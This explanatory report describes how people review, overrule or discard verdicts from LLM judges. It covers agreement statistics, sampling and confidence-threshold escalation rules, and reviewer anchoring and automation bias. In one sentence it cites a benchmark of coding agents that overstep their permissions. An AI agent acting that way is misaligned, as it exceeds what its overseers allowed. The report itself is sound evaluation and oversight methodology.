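# Human supervision of LLM judges: how people check, overrule or discard model verdicts, and which human biases remain

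## What an LLM judge produces and what a human supervisor can do with it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates the output of another AI system. Developers use judges to grade chatbot answers, summaries, code and search results in quantities that would cost too much for people to read. They use the scores to rank models on leaderboards and to train further models. In a supervised pipeline, people review some or all of the judge's verdicts and keep, replace or drop each one they review. "Supervised" here means overseen by people, unlike in supervised machine learning, where it means that a model learns from labelled examples.

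### How a judge works

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and described its usual forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and returns a score. In either form, the prompt can include a reference solution, which helps especially with mathematics.

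The prompt normally contains an instruction, the criteria, the material to evaluate and the reply format. The criteria may be a single line asking for helpfulness and accuracy on a scale of 1 to 10, or a long rubric with a separate yes-or-no question for each requirement. The model then generates text, and an ordinary program extracts a score, a pass or fail, or a preference as the verdict. Extraction can fail independently of the model's judgment. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" mean the same thing, but an extraction rule written for one wording may miss the other, and the error can pass unnoticed.

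Most judges also return a rationale, a written explanation of the verdict. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a user asks how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life and wants three examples. One chatbot repeats itself about the money supply, while the other covers interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as judge, chose the second answer and explained that the first was repetitive and short on clear examples. Some newer judges gather evidence before they return a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses its title term only for systems whose verdict depends on a separate check, such as retrieving a document or running the code under evaluation. A person reviewing such a verdict can inspect the result of the check as well as the rationale.

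Verdicts need checking because judges make errors that their output does not reveal. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions to grade, each with the answers in both orders, it rated an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It failed even on an elementary problem that it could solve when asked directly. Newer models do much better where a right answer exists. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several benchmarks, including JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched 67% of those labels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96%.

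Progress is harder to find on questions of degree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the quality of code summaries, the quality of commit messages (the notes programmers attach to changes) and the readability of code, and found no consistent gain over the older judges from the original studies. Judges also have biases that running them again does not expose, such as favouring an answer for its place in the order. Norman and colleagues found two judges that reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly but still strongly favoured one position.

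### Accepting, overruling and discarding

The reviewer, the person who checks the verdicts, can accept, overrule or discard each one. Accepting a verdict means keeping it as the judge returned it, and overruling it means replacing it with the reviewer's own. Discarding means dropping the verdict, or the whole item, from the results, perhaps because the question turned out to be ambiguous. This changes the denominator of the pass rate, so the rate can shift even when no verdict is overruled. If a system passes 80 of 100 items and the reviewer discards ten of the failures, the pass rate rises from 80% to 89%.

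An invented record for one pairwise item shows what a pipeline should store:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | 0417, systems A and B |
| Judge | model version, prompt version |
| Order shown to the judge | B first, A second |
| Original verdict | B better |
| Rationale | "More detailed and better organised" |
| Order shown to the reviewer | A first, B second |
| Reviewer blind to the verdict? | No |
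| Human decision | Overrule: A better |
| Reason | B cites a law that does not exist |

A correction must not overwrite the judge's original verdict, because otherwise nobody can work out later how often the judge was wrong. Recording the order in which the judge and the reviewer each saw the answers lets an analyst check for position effects in each separately. The record should also show whether the reviewer had seen the verdict before labelling. A reviewer who has already seen "B better" may drift towards it, an effect known as anchoring, so agreement given after seeing the verdict is weaker evidence than the same label given without it.

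Evaluation tools differ in how much of this they keep. LangSmith, a commercial platform, lets a person overrule a judge by opening its score and typing in a correction, according to LangChain's *How to audit evaluator scores*. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can store an explanation and a machine-readable reason with each score. An item can also complete scoring without receiving a score, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, so a discarded verdict need not be recorded as a zero. Rescoring in Inspect creates a new file by default and leaves the original log unchanged, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*. Braintrust, another commercial platform, has a riskier default, in which the last person to save a score overwrites the previous one and reviewers can see each other's scores, according to Braintrust's *blind multi reviewer scoring not supported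 in ui*. A team that needs independent labels has to collect them outside such a tool.

### From manual to automatic evaluation

Search engine researchers had already asked how much of the judging people should keep. Their work depends on relevance judgments, which are decisions on whether a document answers a query. One evaluation campaign needed more than 700 hours of assessors' time to judge 86,000 documents. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, described four levels of automation. At the first, people decide everything, with at most some highlighted text to help them. At the second, AI assistance, people still judge, but may read a model's summary instead of the document or split the task with the model. At the third, human verification, the model produces a judgment, possibly with an explanation, "that humans can accept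 or reject". At the fourth, no person takes part. Most of the group doubted that full automation was the best path to credible research, and they worried that reviewers would not recognise every bias in the judgments they were shown.

The supervised pipeline belongs mainly to human verification, but that level leaves open what the reviewer sees and when.

In *verdict-first review*, the reviewer sees the judge's verdict before forming a judgment. The reviewers for *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI personal assistants, started from model verdicts. They went through all 144 records of the assistants' actions, checked every initial classification of a failure against the record, and decided the final labels. This method suits a team that wants a clean dataset, but it is a poor way to measure the judge, because a high acceptance rate may mean either that the judge is accurate or that the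 reviewers followed it.

In *blind review*, the reviewer labels the item without seeing the judge's verdict or rationale. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), which tests whether models can predict what change a user will ask for next, a person labelled 100 predictions with the judge's results hidden and agreed with the judge on 93. Items with both a verdict and a blind human label form a calibration sample, which supervisors can use to estimate the judge's error rates. However, the reviewer must judge each item from scratch, and someone must still decide what to do when the two labels differ.

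People can also *write the criteria* and let the judge apply them. Faggioli and colleagues describe a scheme in which people write exam questions that a relevant document should answer, and a model counts how many each document answers. People then control what counts as good, but they don't see individual verdicts unless the team adds a check. The check is worth adding because a judge may apply some criteria much better than others. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges applied seven criteria to replies to users showing signs of psychosis, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Agreement with the human consensus ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the judge and the criterion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

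### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, because two raters who both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, then

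κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Suppose that a judge and a blind reviewer label the same 100 answers:

| | Reviewer: pass | Reviewer: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 92 | 4 |
| **Judge: fail** | 3 | 1 |

The judge and the reviewer agree on 93 of the 100 answers, so observed agreement (Po) is 0.93. The judge passes 96% and the reviewer 95%, so chance would produce agreement of 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.914. Kappa is therefore 0.016 / 0.086, or about 0.19. The reviewer finds five bad answers, and the judge catches one of them. A program that passed every answer would reach 95% raw agreement and a kappa of zero.

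The reviewer for *Edit Recommendation* also agreed with the judge on 93 of 100 items, but in that case kappa was 0.86. The difference arises because the team sampled 50 items that the judge had counted as matches and 50 that it had not, which fixed chance agreement at one half. This balance makes it easier to distinguish the judge's skill from chance, but the 93% agreement may not hold for the mix of cases in actual use.

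Rare failures also make kappa hard to interpret in real evaluations. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, reports a kappa between Gemini-3-Flash and human annotators of 0.85 on file-reading violations and −0.01 on damage to the computing environment, a category with very few violations. A low kappa on such a category doesn't show whether the judge missed failures. Another judge that catches both bad answers in a batch of 100 but wrongly fails four good ones has a kappa of only 0.48. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues on these grounds against using kappa to choose a judge when the true labels are known, and recommends the average of the judge's accuracy on each class, which is 0.98 for this judge and 0.58 for the one in the table. The objection is sound under that condition, but in practice the "true" label is often one person's opinion. Publishing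 all four counts lets readers compute whichever measure they need.

Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the items at random. It handles any number of raters and missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can treat a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Correlation can't replace kappa or alpha. In an example from *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a judge that consistently scores 0.3 points below people has a correlation of 0.95 with them but a kappa of 0.45.

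These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, two reviewers agreed on 89.6% of criteria (kappa 0.75), about as often as a single LLM judge agreed with a reviewer (89.9%, kappa 0.74). On other tasks, people agree too little to provide a strong standard. In a study by He and colleagues, nine students who rated the readability of code reached an alpha of just 0.23, and six raters differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for nearly half of the commit messages. Overruling the judge on such an item may only replace one defensible rating with another, so a second reviewer's label is more useful there than a firm correction from the first.

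### One verdict, the judge, or the final score

Supervision can aim at three different things, and work that secures one may do little for the others.

If the goal is to get *one verdict* right, such as whether a particular reply to a patient was safe, somebody has to look at that verdict. Correcting it improves the record for that item but doesn't change any unreviewed item.

When the target is *the judge as an instrument*, the team uses the reviewer's labels to estimate how often the judge errs and on what, then applies that estimate to items nobody has read. One overall figure is rarely enough. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites work on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions (weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones). Kim also objects to the usual practice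 of discarding the human labels and relying on the judge alone once agreement passes some threshold. Kim would keep the labels and use them to correct the final estimate statistically.

That estimate, *the final score of the system under evaluation*, can be right even when many verdicts are wrong. If 800 of 1,000 answers deserve a pass, a judge that wrongly fails 60 and wrongly passes 60 errs on 12% of the answers but still produces the correct pass rate of 80%. A judge whose only mistake is to wrongly pass 60 errs on 6% but produces a pass rate of 86%.

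Faggioli and colleagues found something similar when GPT-3.5 re-judged 10,828 question-passage pairs from a 2021 search competition. With the labels reduced to relevant and not relevant, the model agreed with the human assessors on 70% of the pairs, and kappa was only 0.26. Its labels still ranked the competing systems in much the same order, with the same system on top, but they separated fewer pairs of systems at the usual level of statistical significance (65%, against 72% with human labels, on one standard measure). The individual verdicts were too unreliable to trust, but together they were good enough for a rough ranking. Such a ranking depends on the errors affecting all systems about equally, and Faggioli and colleagues warn that a search system built on the same model as the judge would receive inflated scores.

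## Choosing which verdicts a person checks

Few teams can pay people to read everything a judge grades, so they need a rule for choosing which verdicts a person checks. An invented batch of 1,000 answers makes these rules easier to compare. The judge passes 800 answers and fails 200, but 40 of the passes and 20 of the fails are wrong, and the team doesn't know this. The judge is therefore wrong on 6% of the answers, and the true pass rate is 78%, not 80%.

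### Full review and random audits

Full review shows a person all 60 errors, though the person may not notice every one. It is also the most expensive rule. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, estimates that human evaluation costs roughly $1,000 or more per 1,000 items, compared with $10 to $50 for an LLM judge. Full review makes sense for small datasets in which every label matters, such as the 144 records in *OptionWorld*.

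In a random audit, the team picks verdicts at random and a person labels those items. An audit of 100 verdicts from the batch would find only about six of the 60 errors, so it corrects very little. But because every verdict had the same chance of selection, the error rate in the sample approximates the error rate in the batch. Commey recommends that every application keep a human-reviewed calibration sample, and gives 100 examples as a practical lower bound for an early-stage system. A sample of that size gives only a rough estimate. Even if reviewers find no errors in 100 verdicts, the true error rate could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 30 wrong verdicts in this batch.

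An audit can also show what kind of problem the judge has. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. An expert labelled a random sample of 320 responses, spread across models, tasks and subject areas. Kappa between the judge and the expert was only 0.52 on whether the chatbot had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim, but kappa between two people was barely higher (0.54). Merging the four categories into "kept" and "dropped" raised the judge's kappa to 0.67. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the scale's fine distinctions, which a better judge would not have fixed.

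When one kind of verdict is rare, a team can check equal numbers of each kind. For *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one annotator labelled 101 claims balanced between "supported" and "unsupported" verdicts, and three judges matched these labels on 90.1% to 95.0% of the claims. Balancing shows more clearly how often the judge errs on the rarer verdict, but the sample's raw error rate no longer describes the whole batch. In the invented batch, the judge errs on 10% of fails and 5% of passes. A balanced sample would show an error rate of about 7.5%, and the analyst would have to weight the two halves by their real shares of the batch to recover its 6% rate.

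### Reviewing only one kind of verdict

Many teams check only the fails, because fails create work for somebody. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 verdicts, reviewers read the 200 fails and reverse 20, which raises the pass rate from 80% to 82%.

All 20 reversals are correct, but they move the reported pass rate from two points too high to four points too high. The judge's false fails had been cancelling out half of its false passes, and the review removed only the false fails. More careful reviewers would not help, because none of the 40 false passes is among the verdicts they read. A developer that reviews only its own system's fails can raise its score but never lower it, and reviewing only passes has the opposite effect.

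A blind audit of 100 of the 800 unreviewed passes would expose the problem. It should find about five false passes, which implies 40 among the 800 and a corrected pass rate of 78%. This estimate is rough, because five false passes in 100 are compatible with a true rate between 1.6% and 11.3%, which puts the corrected pass rate between 73% and 81%.

Checking only passes or only rejections is more defensible when a team already knows that most of the judge's errors are of that kind. In *Can MLLMs Reason about Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to judge whether a model's explanation of an image matched what the image showed. They compared the judge's verdicts with human majority labels on 300 further examples. In 78.6% of the disagreements, the judge had rejected an explanation that people accepted, and people upheld 96.4% of its passes. With this judge, reviewers'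 time is better spent on the rejections. But the team could know that only because people had labelled both kinds of verdict, and a new judge or prompt would require another check.

### Swapped answers and split panels

In pairwise comparison, a team can run the judge twice with the answers in opposite orders and send the pair to a person if the winner changes. Unless the answers are tied, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) proposed an early version of this rule. Its method collects several verdicts in each order, measures how evenly they split, and uses that score to pick the examples people should judge.

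A swap test catches position bias but misses cases where a judge prefers the wrong answer in both orders. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no rationale, on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. JEV chose the right answer in both orders on 74.0% of the pairs and changed its verdict on 11.1%. It was therefore wrong in both orders on about 15% of the pairs, and a swap test would flag none of these.

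The rule also finds fewer errors as judges become more consistent. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on at most three of the same 350 pairs but was wrong on 24.

Disagreement between judges can also trigger human review. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) covers whether company reports comply with international accounting standards. Three LLMs labelled 20,000 items, splitting two to one on 8,795 and giving three different labels on 44. Human annotators, who worked blind, received these items first. The 11,161 unanimous items received no human review and became training data. This rule therefore gives people a lot to check, 44% of the items, and misses any error that all three models share.

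LLM judges share errors often enough to limit what comparing their verdicts can catch. Li and colleagues looked at 2,332 items on which JEV gave its verdict a probability of 1. JEV and GPT-6 Astra were both right or both wrong on all but two of them. JEV's accuracy on these items was 97.8%, which leaves about 50 errors, though some are probably mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Comparing the two judges would have exposed at most two errors. Li and colleagues also cite *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), in which three other low-priced judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. There is even less reason to treat unanimity as independent confirmation when a panel prompts one base model in several ways, as in the SE-Jury method that He and colleagues tested.

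### Reviewing below a confidence threshold

A team can also accept the verdicts that the judge is confident about and escalate the rest, but it is hard to know how much confidence is enough. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a way to set the threshold with a statistical guarantee of agreement with people. They worked on pairwise comparison and counted the judge as agreeing with people when it chose the answer that most human annotators preferred.

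Their *selective evaluator* combines a verdict f(x) on item x with a confidence c(x) between 0 and 1. It returns the verdict if c(x) is at least a threshold λ and abstains otherwise. Raising λ makes the accepted verdicts more reliable but lowers coverage, the share of items that receive a verdict.

c(x) could be the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, or a confidence that the model states as a number. Both greatly overestimated how often people would agree with the verdict. With GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, each measure differed from the actual rate of agreement by about 22 percentage points on average.

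Jung and colleagues instead used *simulated annotators*. They showed the model five past choices by one human annotator and asked it to predict that person's choice on the new item. They repeated this with examples from four other annotators and averaged the five sets of probabilities. The answer with the highest average probability became the verdict, and that probability became the confidence, so confidence fell when the simulated annotators disagreed. This cut the average gap to 9.5 points. Imitating real people explains only a little of the gain, because examples with randomly assigned choices still reduced the gap to 11.3 points.

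The threshold comes from a calibration sample of 500 items with human preferences. At each candidate λ, the evaluator accepts some number n of these items and disagrees with people on k of them. The observed rate k/n might be low by luck, so the method uses an upper bound:

R⁺(λ) = sup { R : P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ }

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements among n items if the judge and the person disagree on each with probability R. The bound is the highest true disagreement rate that would still produce k or fewer disagreements with probability at least δ. The search starts at a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step as long as the bound stays at or below α, the highest disagreement rate the user will tolerate.

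Suppose that α and δ are both 0.10. At one threshold the judge accepts 200 calibration items and disagrees with people on 12, or 6%. The upper bound is about 8.8%, so the search continues. At the next threshold it accepts 250 and disagrees on 21. The observed rate of 8.4% is still under 10%, but the bound is about 11%, so the search stops and keeps the previous threshold. The result is the guarantee

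P( f(x) = human preference | c(x) ≥ λ ) ≥ 1 − α,

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration sample. In the example, at least nine in ten calibration samples should produce a threshold above which the judge agrees with people at least 90% of the time.

When a cheap judge abstains on an item, the item can go to a stronger judge with its own threshold. The method calibrates that threshold only on items that the earlier judges left undecided, and divides δ by the number of judges so that the guarantee covers the whole chain.

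Jung and colleagues tested a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, all long superseded, on 1,000 random data splits. On summaries of forum posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the chain accepted 55.7% of the items and met the target in 90.8% of the splits. GPT-4-turbo with a threshold based on the raw observed rate met it in only 47.5%, which shows how much the upper bound matters. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the chain accepted 63.2% of the items and met the target in 91.0% of the splits.

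Higher targets leave much more work for people. In a further test on chatbot conversations, coverage fell from 91% at a 75% target to 32% at a 90% target. People also find the leftover items harder. Annotators' average agreement with their own majority was 0.82 on the items the evaluator abstained on and 0.90 on those it accepted.

### The 2026 successors

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) builds the swap test into the confidence score. The method collects the judge's preference in both orders, averages the probabilities, and treats an average near one half as uncertainty. With a 10% limit on errors, the measured error rate among accepted verdicts was 9.7% to 9.9%, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler baselines under the same limit.

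The search in *Trust or Escalate* assumes that agreement with people falls as confidence falls. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found cases where it does not. They trained a small neural network to rank items on which the judge agrees with people above items on which it disagrees, using about 3,000 extra examples per dataset. They then ran both confidence measures through the same threshold search with newer open models, aiming for 85% agreement in at least 90% of runs:

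| Dataset | Simulated annotators: coverage | Met target | Learned ranking: coverage | Met target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harm) | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The learned ranking did better on all four datasets but fell well short of 90% on two of them. With a second chain of judges, neither method reached 90% on any dataset. Poor ranking therefore can't fully explain the shortfall, and a team should test the guarantee on fresh labels before relying on it.

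On factual questions, a judge may be unsure only because it lacks information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let an uncertain judge search the web and try again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. With a 20% error limit, this raised the share of verdicts accepted from a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 7% to 82% on one set of questions. Under a 5% limit, almost none of its verdicts on those questions were accepted, even with retrieval. For the main results, another LLM supplied the correct labels by comparing each answer with a reference. Items still uncertain after the search are marked for human review, but the experiments left them out and so did not test how well people would handle them.

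The most recent test of escalation uses JEV. Li and colleagues fixed a confidence threshold of 0.9 in advance and sent every verdict below it to GPT-6 Astra. The rule escalated 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs, including 85% of those JEV had judged wrongly. The combination was right on 93.4% of the pairs, against 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the price. A second test used 570 pairs from two tasks on which JEV was weak, with thresholds set from 100 labelled pairs per task. The combination matched GPT-6 Astra's 90.2% accuracy and saved a quarter of the model fees, but it had to escalate 74% of the pairs. If those pairs went to people instead, reviewers would have to read about three quarters of the material.

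### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* applies to the average over all accepted items. Suppose a judge accepts 900 everyday questions and 100 legal ones, and agrees with people on 94% of the everyday questions and 54% of the legal ones. Overall agreement is 90%, which would meet a 90% target even though the legal verdicts are barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this with their own threshold rule. They used GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge and chose a threshold on a mixed sample. On new pairs, the combination beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.8 points on RewardBench, which consists mostly of ordinary preferences, but trailed it by 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Setting a separate threshold for each benchmark helped in simulations with GPT-6 Astra as the stronger judge and 96 labelled pairs. A cautious rule based on a confidence bound lost more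 than two points of accuracy in about 5% of draws with one shared threshold, and in 0.6% with separate thresholds.

The guarantee also assumes that new items come from the same source as the calibration sample. Moderate changes had little effect in the published tests. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on another, and still met their targets in more than 90% of runs. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its web searches about three months later, and errors stayed within the limit even though many of the retrieved pages had changed. A change of task matters more. JEV could stay within half a point of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on RewardBench without escalating any pairs, but to do so on JudgeBench it needed a threshold of 0.99, which escalated 90% of the pairs.

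No confidence threshold works well if the judge is confidently wrong. JEV was vulnerable to polished writing. Among verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9, its error rate was 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. On free-form prose with no reference text, JEV agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time, although its average confidence was 0.91, and its confidence did no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. A calibration sample made up entirely of such prose would reveal the failure, because no useful threshold would pass, but the average can hide the failure if such prose is a small part of a mixed sample.

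Even a guarantee that holds may mean less than it seems to, because the human preference in the formula is a majority label. Meeting a 90% target therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten individual users would accept the verdict. A study by He and colleagues found that when human raters disagree, comparing a judge with a pooled label often makes it appear to match or surpass people.

### Keeping a random audit beside the targeted rule

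Every rule that targets certain verdicts for review leaves others unread, and the reviewed verdicts are a poor guide to the unread ones. Across 1,610 pairs, JEV was wrong on about a quarter of those it escalated and about 2% of those it accepted. Applying the escalated pairs' error rate to the whole set would give an estimate of 25%, but the overall error rate was 9%. Assuming that the accepted pairs were all correct would miss about 22 errors.

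A team with time for 300 reviews might therefore spend 200 on the verdicts that its rule selects and draw the other 100 at random from the rest. Reviewers should label the random items blind and in the same queue as the others, so that they can't tell which verdicts the rule selected. The targeted reviews will correct far more errors, but the team needs the random ones to estimate how many errors remain. If that number rises from month to month, the threshold or the judge needs attention. The team can sample riskier verdicts more heavily, as long as every verdict has a known, nonzero chance of selection so that the analyst can weight the results correctly.

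## What the reviewer sees: anchoring and automation bias

Once a rule has sent a verdict to a human reviewer, the result depends partly on how the reviewer's screen is laid out. Many review tools show the judge's verdict beside the item, with one button to approve it and another to change it. That layout encourages both anchoring and automation bias, and a remedy for one may not fix the other.

*Anchoring* is the tendency for a judgment to move towards a value seen beforehand. Suppose a reviewer would give an answer 5 out of 10 without seeing another score, but the screen shows the judge's 8. The reviewer adjusts down from 8 and stops at 7. This reviewer has read the answer and overruled the judge, but not by enough. Anchoring can also happen when the first score comes from a colleague or is correct.

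*Automation bias* means following a machine's output even when the available evidence shows it is wrong. For instance, a judge passes an answer that cites a nonexistent law, and the reviewer approves the pass without looking the law up. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that research on automation separates errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. A reviewer can make an error of commission by approving an unjustified fail, and an error of omission by checking only the points the judge's rationale mentions.

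An approve-or-change screen encourages anchoring because the reviewer starts from the judge's verdict and never has to state an independent one. It encourages automation bias because approval takes one click, while a change takes a further choice and often a written reason. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal et al., 2024) describes a real system of this kind, RisCanvi, which rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials either validate or modify its rating. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't show how many mistakes the officials let through, because the 3.2% covers ratings of every kind and a high-risk rating isn't necessarily a mistake when the prisoner doesn't reoffend. To measure the bias, researchers have to give people the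 same items with and without the machine's output.

### How suggestions inflate a model's measured accuracy

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran such an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main dataset contained 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about the Covid-19 pandemic and vaccination. For each excerpt, workers chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". A second dataset contained 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston before the 2021 mayoral election, with 41 labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

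A control group worked without suggestions. On the New York data, three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had chosen, each in a different form:

- a list under the heading "Suggested tags"
- the same list under the heading "Suggested tags from AI"
- answer options that the form had already highlighted.

Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain list with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on the Boston data.

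Without suggestions, a majority of workers applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, a majority applied 81% to 87%, depending on the form. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers applied rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the form had highlighted the options in advance. The excerpts and GPT-4's labels were the same in all four groups, so the suggestions are by far the most likely cause.

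The team then scored GPT-4 against the human labels using F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen the plain list of its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. On one label, "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

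A team that measures its judge against labels from reviewers who saw the judge's verdicts first risks the same inflation. Suppose a judge agrees with blind reviewers on 70 of 100 items. If seeing the verdict first makes reviewers drop half of their 30 objections, measured agreement rises to 85% even though the judge hasn't improved. Adding a second reviewer doesn't solve the problem, because people who lean towards the same suggestion also agree more with each other, which makes their agreement falsely reassuring.

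The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the conversations. In the control group, "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for vaccination decisions, occurring four times. Among workers who saw the plain list, it occurred 19 times and tied for second place.

Suggestions saved no time. Workers in the control group spent an average of 54 seconds per annotation, compared with 66 seconds for those with highlighted options and about 78 seconds for those with either list. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference, so the experiment doesn't establish that suggestions slow people down. The assisted workers reported more confidence in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the control group, so they were probably still reading.

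The experiment measures how much suggestions change people's labels, but not whether the changes make the labels worse. The labels are subjective and there is no expert answer key, so some workers who accepted a suggestion may have noticed something they had missed. Crowdworkers may also accept suggestions more readily than specialists would. Both models are now old, and a better one would make more suggestions worth accepting. Following it would then do less harm, but labels influenced by its suggestions would still be unfit for measuring how good the model is.

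### Judging before or after the advice

Agudo and colleagues used cases with a known answer, so they could count errors. Participants read witness statements that pointed towards a defendant's guilt or innocence. The researchers also wrote ratings that put the probability of guilt as high or low, and presented them as the output of an AI system.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three cases, and in the last case the AI contradicted the witnesses. One group saw the AI's rating first and confirmed or modified it, then gave their own judgment with the rating off the screen. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. Both groups chose from high, medium and low. The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three. This experiment left out the more ambiguous statements, and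 people gave their own judgments on a scale of 0 to 100.

When the AI was wrong, the groups performed as follows:

| | AI first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| Own judgment correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Confirm-or-modify decision correct | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Followed the AI | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| Average guilt rating when witnesses suggested innocence | 28.2 | 18.1 |
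| Average guilt rating when witnesses suggested guilt | 70.8 | 79.8 |
| All three confirm-or-modify decisions correct | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| Followed the AI at least once | 24.2% | 21.1% |

People's own judgments were clearly better when they made them before seeing the wrong rating. On the confirm-or-modify screen, the order made no significant difference to accuracy in either experiment.

Of the 76 people in the first experiment who saw the AI's rating first, 15 followed it, 26 gave the correct answer and 35 chose "medium". Those 35 apparently noticed that the rating clashed with the evidence and then compromised between the two, so automation bias probably affected more people than the 15 who followed the AI outright. A pipeline that records only whether reviewers approved or changed a verdict would count all 35 as successful corrections.

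Deciding before seeing the AI's rating also protected only the first decision. Of the 74 people who did this, 49 were right at first, but only 32 were right after seeing the rating. A pipeline that collects a blind label and then lets the reviewer revise it should therefore keep both labels and use the blind one to measure the judge. Agudo and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that a person decides, the AI offers a second opinion to catch human mistakes, and a third party settles any disagreement.

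Keeping advice back may make people less accurate, because most advice is right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of those who saw the AI first were right on both cases where it was correct, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. The second experiment, which had more people and more cases, found no significant difference of this kind. Both experiments used laypeople, and the statements mostly supported one conclusion, so a wrong rating was easier to spot than a subtle error in a long chatbot answer would be. Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and others, in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who decided first did better and followed wrong advice less often, but they still followed some of it.

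### Expert reviewers, and people who ignore good advice

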